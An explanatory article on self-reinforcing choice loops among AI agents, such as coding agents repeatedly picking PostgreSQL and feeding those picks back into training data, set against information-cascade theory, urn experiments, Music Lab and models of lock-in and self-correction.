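# Self-Reinforcing Choice Loops Among AI Agents

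## What is a self-reinforcing choice loop?

A self-reinforcing choice loop, or choice loop, is a cycle in which earlier agents' choices change what later agents see or learn, and therefore what they choose. People form such loops when they buy from a bestseller list. AI agents, programs that use large language models (LLMs) to carry out tasks for someone, form them too. They now select products, suppliers, software and sometimes other agents, and each selection leaves a trace that a later agent may read.

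The whole cycle can be seen in software development. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of GitHub projects, defines a coding agent as an LLM that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. Suppose a developer starts a new project and asks such an agent to add a database, without naming one. The agent picks PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. As Ong and Vikati (2026) point out in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, the agent then installs the software, sets up the connection and commits the finished code, so the developer ships whatever the agent picked. The developer publishes the project on GitHub, the largest public store of code. Some months later, an AI company collects public code to train its next model, and the collection now includes one more project that uses PostgreSQL. When this happens across many thousands of projects, the next model is trained on more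 examples of PostgreSQL than its predecessor was, and it picks PostgreSQL more readily when another developer makes the same request.

It matters that the project is new. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* quotes the built-in instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which tell it to use the libraries a project already has. A new project has none, so the choice depends on what the model learned in training.

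Some links in the loop have better evidence than others. For the link from agents' picks to real use, Supabase (2026), a company whose platform runs on PostgreSQL, announced that its number of databases had grown by 600 per cent in a year and that Claude Code had been the largest contributor since January. The figure is the company's own, from a funding announcement, but the direction is hard to doubt. For the link back to training, *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes how AI-written code passes through GitHub into the next training corpus, though it is concerned with models inheriting each other's errors, not with product choice. Ong lays out the full cycle in seven steps and says he has not measured it end to end. Measured tool preferences also do not all move as the cycle predicts. PostgreSQL's share of database picks fell from 58 per cent in the February 2026 tests to 53 per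 cent in Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, which put the same requests to a newer model.

### Three channels

One agent's choice can reach another through a popularity cue, through a shared record, or through retraining.

A popularity cue, such as a count, a rank or a bestseller badge, influences an agent at the moment of choice. It shows the agent selection signals, which record that something was chosen (a download, a purchase, an import) but not how it turned out. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a minimal version of this process in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. LLM agents took turns recommending songs from a list of 48, and each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent acted. The delay between one agent's choice and its effect on another is a single turn, which takes seconds.

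Shared memory and reputation records outlast the task and work over days. They may hold selection signals and also outcome signals, which record how a choice turned out, such as a passed test, a return, or a verified defect. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a memory system in which agents serving different users pool their experience while each user's preferences stay private. A simpler form of shared memory is the instruction file a coding agent reads when it opens a project. Ong estimates that one such file, placed in a popular template, steers every project copied from it within days.

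Outcome signals such as reviews are more informative than download counts, but an option produces outcomes only after someone chooses it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which LLM agents hire carriers and review each delivery, so a carrier that nobody hires gets no reviews. *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agent marketplaces, rates a provider for a given buyer from the payment histories of buyers who use the same providers, so a newly listed provider stays unrated until at least one of those buyers adopts it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites theoretical work in which long, favourable records draw customers inefficiently towards a few agents, so erasing some records can help.

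A record of past choices can concentrate later choices without detectably improving the results. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one text passage each. Two passages held the evidence for a question and four were distractors, and no agent knew which peers had the evidence. Over three rounds, each agent read one answer from the previous round, usually a peer's, and revised its own, while a selection program learned which consultations led to good revisions. The researchers saved what the program had learned over 40 questions and reused it on 40 more. Agents that started with the saved record spread their consultations over fewer peers than agents that started afresh, in 11 of 12 paired runs on each of two models. They also consulted the other evidence holders more often, by four to five percentage points.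 The accuracy of the final answers did not detectably change. The estimate was 1.26 points lower on one model and 0.23 points higher on the other, and both intervals included zero.

Retraining is the slow channel, taking months to years by Ong's estimate. The dates of Amplifying's tests fit the short end of that range, since models whose training data ran to January 2026 were answering developers' requests by June. Unlike the other two channels, retraining's influence is invisible when the agent chooses. An agent that sees no counts and has no memory still carries earlier agents' choices in its weights, as does every other copy of the model.

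### Quality without popularity

An incumbent is an option that already leads in use, reviews or presence in training data. Lock-in is a lead that persists even though a better option is available and choosers would pick it if they judged independently. Many incumbents are good, so a finding of lock-in needs evidence, other than popularity, that another option is better. If downloads measured database quality, for example, the most downloaded database would be the best by definition, and lock-in could never occur.

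Researchers use two measures of quality that try to exclude the effect of popularity. One is the share an option wins when choosers cannot see what others chose, and "quality" here means that share unless another measure is named. Salganik, Dodds and Watts introduced this design in their 2006 paper *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, which reports an experiment now usually called Music Lab. They let 14,341 people download unknown songs, and only some of them could see earlier participants' choices. Hashemi and colleagues used the same design with LLMs, and 1,440 agents per model chose in isolation to set the baseline.

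Isolating a model hides the counts and records of others' choices, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Hashemi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a music generator to write new songs, which no model could have encountered before. That approach can't work for PostgreSQL, because a model that picks it in isolation has already read many projects in which someone else picked it.

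The other measure is performance, meaning how often the code passes its tests, how fast it runs, and how many defects it has. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) tested six LLMs on 170 software libraries and found significant gaps in the quality of the resulting code for 11.17 per cent of library pairs. Its motivating example is a pair with similar functions and popularity, so performance can reveal differences that popularity does not. But *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that LLMs succeed more often with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones. If this is because they have seen more examples of the mainstream ones, then testing how well an agent uses a tool partly measures how popular the tool was. Running speed, or the number of defects in code written by skilled human programmers, would be less affected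 by this problem.

There is disagreement about whether the incumbent tool is "better," which depends on whether one counts the agent's fluency with it, an advantage that earlier choices may have created. A developer who will have an agent write the code benefits from that fluency, so choosing the tool the agent handles best is sensible. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, saying that his team picked its own tools for this reason.

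### Three explanations of a 90 per cent share

When most choices go to one option, that option may be better than the others. The agents may instead be choosing alike because they share a model or training data, which is called correlated choice and can happen even if no agent sees another's choice. Or earlier choices of that option may be making later agents more likely to choose it.

Ezaki and colleagues found correlated choices on the first day of their simulation, before any agent's choice could affect another's. There were twenty carriers, but when the agents ran on an OpenAI model, a single one received about 70 per cent of the requests or more. Agents running on Anthropic's and Google's models also made that carrier their most frequent first choice. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers, so each agent's pick was reasonable, and the carrier's advantages also help explain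 why the agents agreed. Errors can be correlated too. Hadfield and Koh note that when firms run copies of one agent, its mistakes do not average out as the scattered mistakes of different people would.

The tendency of earlier choices to attract more of the same has several older names. Sociologists call it cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who have. Robert Merton used the latter term in 1968 for the habit of crediting famous scientists over obscure ones for the same discovery. Network scientists call it preferential attachment, a mechanical rule under which an option gains new choices in proportion to those it already has. The process can start with an information cascade, in which choosers rationally copy their predecessors against their own evidence.

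We can learn little from a market share. For example, suppose there are two databases, A and B, and 900 of 1,000 new projects use A.

Suppose A is better than B, and nine in ten choosers who judge for themselves prefer it. A ends up with about 900 projects. Now suppose A and B are equally good, but all 1,000 agents run on one model that, because of its training, answers "A" nine times in ten. A again ends up with about 900, even though no agent sees what another chose.

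Finally, suppose A and B are equally good and the agents have no habit, but they copy earlier choices. The record starts with one project on each database, and each new agent picks A with a probability equal to A's current share of the record. This process is called a Pólya urn. With this starting point, every count of new choices for A from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely after 1,000 choices. A therefore gets 900 or more in 101 cases out of 1,001, about 10 per cent, and so does B. In about one such market in five, one database ends up with at least 90 per cent of the choices, and chance determines which one.

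| Why A has 90 per cent | A's share when the same model chooses in isolation | A's share if the market runs again from the start | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | about 90 per cent | about 90 per cent each time | A ahead |
| Agents share a habit | about 90 per cent | about 90 per cent each time | equal |
| Agents copy earlier choices | about 50 per cent | anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent | equal |

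Isolated choices by one model could reflect either a better product or a shared habit. Distinguishing the two requires performance data or a model with a different training history. There is no lock-in in any of the three markets, because B is never better than A. It would be lock-in if B performed better and won 60 per cent of isolated choices, but A still held 90 per cent after thousands more projects.

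### Evidence that identifies a loop

The most direct test is to run the same market several times. Hashemi and colleagues ran each model in eight separate "worlds" where agents saw counts in a randomly ordered list, and in eight more where the list was sorted from most to least recommended. Every world had the same songs, and all counts started at zero. They measured unpredictability as Music Lab did, by the average gap in a song's market share between two worlds, over all pairs of worlds and all songs. In the two-database example, two copying markets would differ by 33 percentage points on average, and two markets of independent choosers by about one.

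The replicas must all start from the same conditions, though. Ezaki and colleagues also saw outcomes vary widely from run to run, but each run drew a new set of carriers. They attribute 76 per cent of the variation in final concentration to which market was drawn, and say that isolating the effect of history would require repeated runs of one fixed market.

Researchers can also assign early advantages at random. Because random assignment ignores quality, if the recipients do better on average afterward, the head start must be the cause. In the copying market, one extra early project on A raises A's expected final share from a half to two thirds, but it has no effect when agents judge for themselves. Hashemi and colleagues cite experiments with people in which a single arbitrary positive rating set off herding, and others in which small arbitrary advantages led to further success in several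 social settings.

Chu and colleagues ran a similar test on shared memory by reassigning the saved records to the wrong peers. On average, the misplaced records still narrowed the agents' choice of peers to consult, by roughly half to two thirds as much as the correct records did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the effect is small and about a third of the records about evidence holders still ended up with an evidence holder by chance.

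Neither test is practical at full scale for retraining, because nobody can rerun GitHub. The remaining option is to follow one market over time, but the copying example shows how this can fail. The choices in a Pólya urn have exactly the same statistical pattern as independent choices between products whose appeal was fixed at random before the start, so the two cannot be distinguished by analysing that one sequence, however long it is. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* describes this problem in the study of scientific careers. Analyses of career records had attributed differences in success to lasting differences between scientists, while field experiments found that success leads to further success. The paper argues that reinforcement can itself produce data that look like lasting differences in talent.

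Following a market over time therefore helps most when something outside it changes, such as when a better product enters or a new model is released. Amplifying put the same requests to successive Claude models, but those models differ in more than their training data. Two with the same cutoff date picked the same tool on only 80 per cent of the 248 requests they shared.

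## Why would an agent copy earlier choices against its own evidence?

An agent can rationally copy earlier choices against its own evidence because the earlier choosers may have known something it does not. Two papers published in 1992 built the theory of information cascades on this idea. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) introduces it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each of 100 people also has a private hint, all equally reliable, and 99 of the hints favour B. The one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's hint favoured A, which cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51 per cent and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same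 position she was. All 100 end up at A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

Everyone in this story reasons soundly, but each choice is also evidence for the people who choose later, and no one has any reason to take that into account. Banerjee calls this the herd externality. If the second person had followed her own hint, the third would have known of two hints for B (the second person's and the third person's own) against one for A. She would have gone to B, and so would everyone after her.

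### A cascade between two databases

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, set out a version that is easier to compute and fits the choice between databases A and B. Suppose A is better, but the agents start out thinking the two equally likely to be better. Each agent runs a small private test that favours the better database with probability p, here 2/3. The agents choose one after another. Each sees the earlier choices but not the earlier test results, and nobody learns how a choice turned out. If the earlier choices and its own test together leave an agent with even odds, it follows its test. If the agents chose in isolation, two thirds of them would choose A on average.

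A test result for A doubles the odds that A is better (2/3 divided by 1/3), and a result for B halves them. So the odds depend only on how many more results favour one database than the other.

The first agent follows its test, so its choice reveals the result. The second agent's choice also reveals its result. If that result agrees with the first choice, the agent picks the same database, and if not, the odds are even and it follows its test. If both agents pick A, the third agent faces odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A before looking at its own test. A result for B would cut the odds to 2 to 1, which still favours A, so the third agent picks A either way and a cascade begins. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third choice and faces the same odds of 4 to 1, as does every agent after it. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in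 the same position as the first.

The first two agents are both right with probability p² = 4/9 and both wrong with probability (1−p)² = 1/9. Otherwise they split, and the next pair faces the same chances again. A cascade is therefore certain to start eventually, and the chance that none has started after ten agents is below 2 per cent. The probability that it settles on the worse database is

(1−p)² / (p² + (1−p)²) = (1/9) / (5/9) = 1/5.

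This formula does not depend on the number of agents, so nearly everyone uses B in one market out of five, whether a hundred agents follow or a million. This is lock-in, because agents judging independently would pick A twice as often as B.

| Accuracy of each private test | Wrong choices when judging alone | Wrong cascades, ties broken by own test | Wrong cascades, ties broken by a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
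| 55% | 45% | 40% | 43% |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 37% |
| 67% | 33% | 20% | 29% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 6% |

Bikhchandani and his co-authors used the coin-flip rule in their worked example. It makes the second agent's choice less informative, so more cascades go wrong. Under either rule, the typical later agent does better by copying than by judging alone, but the group does worse than it would if agents shared their evidence. If 100 agents published their test results, a majority of the results would favour the worse database less than once in a thousand times.

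Suppose a developer now finds 1,000 projects, all on A. The first two choices each doubled the odds on A, bringing them to 4 to 1. The third agent would have chosen A whichever database was better, so its choice doesn't change the odds, and neither do the 997 after it. If the same 1,000 agents had chosen in isolation and all picked A, the record would look identical, but the odds would be 2^1000 (a 302-digit number) to 1.

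In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a chooser needs only the difference between the two options' totals, so a summary works as well as a full history. They give aggregate sales figures as an example. A rational agent who understands how its predecessors reasoned would treat a lead of 800 exactly like a lead of two. Whether real choosers do so depends on their response curve (the probability of picking an option, given its share of past choices), which has to be measured by experiment.

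A slightly more accurate first agent can lead all later agents to ignore their own evidence. Suppose everyone knows that the first agent's test is right 68 per cent of the time and everyone else's 67 per cent. The second agent and all later agents then defer to the first, and the whole market is right 68 per cent of the time instead of 80. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call such a first agent a fashion leader in their survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. They mention that judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected judge from settling the case by speaking first.

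Banerjee shows that people who do not yet know their place in the queue may all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the database example, if the first 21 agents chose without seeing one another's choices, there would be only about a 6 per cent chance that most of them picked the worse database.

### How a cascade ends

A third piece of evidence can overturn a cascade that rests on two. Suppose the market has settled on B, the worse database, and someone publishes a benchmark that favours A and is exactly as reliable as one agent's private test. The odds on B drop from 4:1 to 2:1. An agent whose own test favours A is now at even odds and follows the test, so agents' choices again reveal their test results. The market then ends up on A with probability 8/15. A benchmark can also wrongly favour B during a cascade on A, but this leads to a lasting switch to B only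 one time in 15. Overall, one public test after the cascade has formed lowers the chance of ending on the worse database from 20 per cent to just under 15, however many projects already use the leader.

Repeated public signals make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect when private signals are right 75 per cent of the time. Without public signals, the 1,000th chooser is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand choosers raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

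A cascade can also end without new evidence if agents begin to suspect that the old ranking no longer applies, as they might after both databases release major new versions. In the example, an agent's own test starts to affect its choice again once the agent thinks there is at least a 4 in 9 chance that the ranking has been redrawn.

This fragility distinguishes a cascade from other reasons for conformity. When an option becomes more useful as more people use it, a small amount of contrary evidence will not dislodge it. Some of PostgreSQL's lead probably comes from this effect, because its many users produce tutorials, extensions, and the code that makes agents fluent with it. A published benchmark could quickly end a lead that rested only on agents inferring quality from each other's picks, but it would not remove the advantages that PostgreSQL gets from its many users.

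### Where cascades do not arise

Cascades require a limit on the strength of private evidence. No test in the example shifts the odds by more than a factor of two, so none can outweigh odds of 4 to 1. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that herds can settle on the wrong option only if private evidence has such a limit. The survey gives two cases in which each agent sees a private score s between 0 and 1. If the score has density 1/2 + s when A is better and 3/2 − s when B is better, no score can shift the odds by more than a factor of three. If the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, a score close enough to either end can shift the odds by any factor, so whatever the public odds, some agent may see a score strong enough to overrule them.

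However, according to the survey, no data could distinguish a market where very strong signals are extremely rare from one where they do not exist. Learning can also be so slow that it looks the same as a permanent mistake.

A wider range of actions can also prevent cascades, because finer choices reveal more about each agent's evidence. An agent that splits its workload between two databases in proportion to its confidence shows others roughly how confident it is. But adding a few options can backfire. In one of the survey's examples, private signals are right 70 per cent of the time and the penalty grows with the square of the error. With two extreme options, the first agent follows its signal. A third option halfway between them is safer, so the first agent takes it whatever its signal was, and every later agent copies it. If the distance between the extremes is 1, the typical long-run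 error is 0.5 with three options and less than 0.2 with five evenly spaced ones.

Differences in taste have a less certain effect. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers found in *Social learning with private and common values* that when each chooser also has a private preference, the sequence of choices eventually reveals the truth under weak conditions. But Smith and Sørensen identified cases with several types of chooser in which learning stalls and each type keeps splitting between the two options forever.

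In the model, the problem would be solved if each agent posted its test result beside its choice. The results would keep accumulating even after all the agents had started making the same choice, and later agents would eventually be almost certain which database was better.

### Urn experiments with people

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the model into a game. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for correct guesses. Each ball drawn had a 2/3 chance of matching the urn's majority letter. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which early guesses made it rational to copy.

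Their sequences were only six people long. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people, with private signals that were right 5/9 or 6/9 of the time. All 322 sequences contained a cascade, and in 297 of them somebody broke it. Among the 116 sequences of 40 people, only 8 had a cascade that held to the end. In 84 per cent of breaks, the person's private signal contradicted the herd. New cascades often formed after a break, and when the direction changed, it was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

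These deviations change how much evidence a long run of identical choices provides. Goeree and colleagues report that in Anderson and Holt's experiment, people with a contradictory ball went against the cascade more than 25 per cent of the time, and people with a confirming ball did so nearly 5 per cent of the time. If those rates were exactly 25 and 5 per cent, and everybody knew it, each additional person who followed a cascade on A would raise the odds on A by about 8 per cent, because some of those with contrary evidence would have broken away. Ten such choices would more than double the odds, whereas under perfect rationality they would add nothing. One person breaking away would cut the odds by more than a third. Goeree and colleagues proved a general version of this result for people who make mistakes, but make them less often when they have more to lose. Every choice is then informative,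 and beliefs converge on the truth.

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2010 meta-study in which the economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled experiments of this kind. He found that people follow their own signal more often than would be best for them, given how others actually behave. A 2013 re-analysis with more data found the same tendency, but weaker. Later work found it only when a person's own signal conflicted with others' choices, which is the situation that matters for cascades.

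This stubbornness hurts the individual agent but helps the group. If all agents in the database example ignored the crowd until one database led by k choices, the chance of a wrong cascade would be (1−p)^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k), which is 1/3 for a lead of one, 1/5 for two, 1/9 for three and 1/17 for four. Rational agents start copying at a lead of two. An agent that instead follows its own test against the crowd at that point picks a database with only a one in three chance of being better, but its choice gives every later agent another piece of evidence.

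Copying others can improve people's choices. Agranov and colleagues put participants into groups of eight, who spent 20 rounds guessing the colour of an urn from signals that were right 60 per cent of the time. Some groups saw all members' signals, and others also saw each other's past guesses. The guesses added no information, yet participants who saw them did better. They relied on others mostly when the signals were nearly balanced and hard to count. Copying helped here because participants benefited from other people's counting, and because new public evidence arrived every round.

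### How well the model fits AI agents

As in the cascade model, AI agents in a market choose at different times, and popularity cues show them what others chose but not why. The model also requires agents to weigh that information sensibly. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested this on nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, and was told how accurate the clue and each adviser were. In a medical task where the clue and the advisers were each right two thirds of the time, the language models picked the more probable diagnosis at least 94 per cent of the time when the evidence favoured one. When the clue and the advice cancelled out, they followed their own clue 54 per cent of the time, which is close to the coin rule. A sequence of such agents would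 end in a wrong cascade about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if they always followed their own clue in a tie.

In a legal task, where clues and advisers were right only 55 per cent of the time, the models gave advisers' decisions about one and a half times the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes, and gave their own clue about four fifths of its prescribed weight. They also followed their own clue in only 40 per cent of ties. So these models copied most when the choices they copied were least informative. The tasks differed in subject as well as accuracy, so the legal setting may explain part of the difference. The experiment also contained no loop, because the experimenters fixed the advisers' decisions. Hashemi and colleagues note that social influence need not lead to a cascade unless choices feed back into the signal that later agents see. People also go along with a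 group for approval, as in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, and the cascade model leaves that motive out.

Earlier choices are worth copying only if they reflect evidence, and they may not. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an experiment using LLMs as participants. Four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay, and some of them know whether the product is good. With some models, the informed consumers' purchases did not reliably show what they knew, so an agent that treats those purchases as evidence will follow noise.

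Making agents explain their choices may not give later agents independent evidence, though in the theory visible reasons do. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes agents that assess applications one after another. Models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed with each other over 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected errors less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The paper attributes this partly to rationales that sound authoritative and discourage dissent. However, copies of one model might agree this often even if they assessed the applications separately.

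The cascade theory fits worst when agents share a model, because it assumes that each agent has an independent private signal. If the first two agents use the same model and see the same search results, the second may repeat the first one's error. In the extreme case, where every agent receives the same signal, they all choose alike and are wrong one time in three instead of one in five. After two matching choices, an observer who assumes independence will put the odds that they are right at 4 to 1, when the odds are 2 to 1. Hiding the counts would not help then, because no agent has contrary evidence to act on.

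Agents can fail to act independently even when they try to. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports on a task that requires agents not to conform. Each agent decides whether to participate, without communicating, and the group succeeds if the fraction who participate is close to a target. Agents could do well by each randomising separately, but their shared inputs interfered with this.

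Whoever supplies the private signals can also influence the outcome. In Arghal, He and colleagues' *Steering the Herd* (2025), a planner, such as a recommendation system, controls how accurate each agent's signal is. An agent uses its signal only if it is at least as reliable as the public belief. If the public belief is 60 per cent in favour of a restaurant, a signal that is right two thirds of the time can still change an agent's mind, but the agent will ignore one that is right 55 per cent of the time. A planner paid by the restaurant therefore sometimes gains by making the signals less accurate, without lying. When LLMs played both planner and agents, the planner's behaviour broadly followed the theory, with deviations that suggested the models were not reasoning by Bayes' rule.

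An AI agent can get its own evidence by running a test in its user's project, but that takes time and computing power. In the database example, the second agent is right two thirds of the time if it simply copies the first. Running its own test as well doesn't improve those odds, because a result that agrees with the first agent's choice changes nothing and one that disagrees only produces a tie. The agent will therefore skip the test if it takes any time or computing power at all. Every later agent is in the same position, so the whole market depends on the first agent's test.

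## When does an early lead last among human choosers?

People often broke cascades in the urn experiments, but 40 choices are too few to show whether an early lead for the worse option eventually disappears. Whether it does depends on the shape of the response curve. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) shows that a worse option keeps its lead only if the next chooser picks it with a probability at least equal to its past share.

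### The response curve and the diagonal

When people choose between a worse option, A, and a better one, B, a response curve on a square graph can plot the probability that the next chooser picks A (vertical axis) against A's share of past choices (horizontal axis). The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the probability of picking A is higher than A's past share, so that share tends to rise. Where the curve is below the diagonal, A's share tends to fall.

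In a Pólya urn, the probability that the next choice is A equals A's current share, so the response curve is the diagonal. Nothing pulls the share up or down, so early luck lasts. When people ignore everyone else's choices, the response curve is a flat line at the height of A's quality.

Van de Rijt's example lies between these two. Only 15 per cent of people would choose A over B if they judged alone, but by accident 95 per cent of the early choosers picked A. Suppose later choosers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd. They then pick A 55 per cent of the time, halfway between 15 and 95. After a second group the same size as the first has chosen at that rate, A's overall share is 75 per cent. The next choosers pick A 45 per cent of the time, so B wins most new choices and A's share keeps falling towards 15 per cent. This movement of popularity back towards quality is called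 self-correction, and it happens here even though the crowd strongly influences everyone.

### How long correction takes

The example generalizes to a weight w on past choices and 1 − w on quality. If A's share of past choices is s and its quality is q, the next chooser picks A with probability ws + (1 − w)q. After n choices, the next one moves the share 1/(n + 1) of the way toward 1 if the chooser picks A, and toward 0 otherwise. On average, each choice therefore closes a fraction (1 − w)/(n + 1) of the gap between share and quality. Over many choices, the average gap shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−w).

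Halving the gap therefore takes 2^(1/(1−w)) times as many choices, or 4 times as many when w is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many when w is 0.9. The table applies the rule to van de Rijt's example, assuming that A won 95 of the first 100 choices.

| Weight on past choices | Growth in the number of choices that halves the gap | Total choices when B takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | about 230 |
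| 0.5 | 4 times | about 520 |
| 0.7 | 10 times | about 1,600 |
| 0.8 | 32 times | about 6,200 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | about 390,000 |
| 1 | never | never |

Correction slows because each new choice counts for less in a longer record. It also takes longer when the early record is larger. If A had won 9,500 of the first 10,000 choices, every total in the last column would be a hundred times larger. A lead that must vanish in the long run can therefore outlast the product. Van de Rijt similarly points out that someone who fakes early popularity can profit before the market corrects itself.

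As long as w is below 1, a straight response curve crosses the diagonal only once, at A's quality, so A's share always returns there. An S-shaped curve can cross three times. Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer A when they judge alone, but nine times in ten a chooser instead asks three randomly picked predecessors what they chose and copies the majority. This exaggerates a lead. If 80 per cent of past choices went to A, the majority of three will favour A about 90 per cent of the time. The response curve is 0.9(3s² − 2s³) + 0.04. If A's share starts below about 53 per cent, it drifts down to about 5 per cent. If it starts above that, it settles near 93 per cent, although most people prefer B. The cascade model produces a more extreme curve, because once a cascade on A begins, the next chooser picks A with certainty.

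### When use itself adds value

Lock-in can also happen when nobody copies anybody. The economist W. Brian Arthur circulated a model of this in 1983 and published its best-known version in 1989. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, choosers know exactly what each technology would be worth to them. They care how many people have already adopted a technology because it improves as people gain experience with it.

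In the model, half the choosers prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose those who prefer A start with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, those who prefer B start with 6 from A and 10 from B, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. Then people who prefer A switch to B once B leads by more than 20 adopters, and people who prefer B switch to A once A leads by more than 40. Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one at random. Once the lead passes either limit, everyone who arrives chooses the leading technology, so its lead can no longer shrink. Arthur calls these limits absorbing barriers.

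The gambler's ruin formula, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also uses, gives the chance of reaching each barrier first. With these numbers, A takes the whole market with probability 21/62, about one time in three, even though its average payoff before anyone has adopted is lower than B's (8 against 9).

Once A is 1,000 adopters ahead, someone who naturally prefers B would lose 96 units by choosing it, so A is the better choice. A small subsidy for B would not change that. Arthur contrasts this with technologies that get worse with use, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In that case, the barriers push the lead back towards the middle, and the two technologies share the market.

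Railways show the same effect. *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. But a song doesn't sound any better after 1,000 strangers have downloaded it, so experiments with songs measure how popularity affects choices purely as information.

### Music Lab

Salganik and colleagues ran Music Lab twice, with different participants but the same 48 songs by unknown bands. Most participants came from a website popular with American teenagers. They picked songs from a menu, rated each one while it played, and could then download it. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight worlds of about 700 people each, and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second,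 each world listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song on top.

In all sixteen worlds, the counts made downloads more unequal than among people who chose without them, and inequality was greater when the lists were sorted. A song's market share also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Inequality and unpredictability had both become fairly stable by the time the last participants arrived, so Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would probably not have changed the results much.

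Van de Rijt re-analysed the same data and reached a different conclusion about how the rankings in each world would develop. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the ranking in each half matched the independent group's ranking. In the first experiment, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half. Choices based purely on quality would have given about 0.79 in a later half of that size, because small samples rarely match perfectly. In the second experiment, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for choices based purely on quality.

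The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Salganik and colleagues compared the sizes of market shares, and van de Rijt compared their order. A song can come first in two worlds and still win twice as many downloads in one of them. Van de Rijt accepts that popularity exaggerates differences in this way, but lock-in requires a worse song to stay ahead of a better one. The first experiment supports him well on that question. The sorted lists support him less well, because they were still short of the benchmark at the end, and one of the eight worlds had moved away from it, from 0.52 to 0.46. In both halves, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere beat the song that came first in all the other worlds there. Van de Rijt says he can't tell whether this was noise.

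In a harder test, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts in two worlds after a start-up period. The most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded, the second most with the second least, and so on through all 48 songs, which also reversed the order of the list. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap put the worse song ahead. The false counts raised downloads of the worse songs, but van de Rijt found that the false lead then shrank in all 20 pairs, and that in most of them the better song received more downloads after the swap than the worse one. Among the later half of participants, the best song beat the worst by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by only 75 to 74 in the other. The experiment ended while the correction was still going on.

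*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) helps explain why people who see a false ranking undo it. It split each participant's behaviour into a decision to listen and a decision to download, and found that popularity affected only the decision to listen. A high download count could therefore lead more people to listen to a poor song, but it did not make those listeners more likely to download it. The few people who reached a good song at the bottom of the list were still likely to download it.

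This could also explain why the early rankings were inaccurate, even with no false counts. Van de Rijt suggests that participants could not try all 48 songs. The first participants had no counts to guide them, so many missed the best songs and downloaded mediocre ones. As the counts improved, later participants spent more of their listening time on good songs.

### Measured points on the curve

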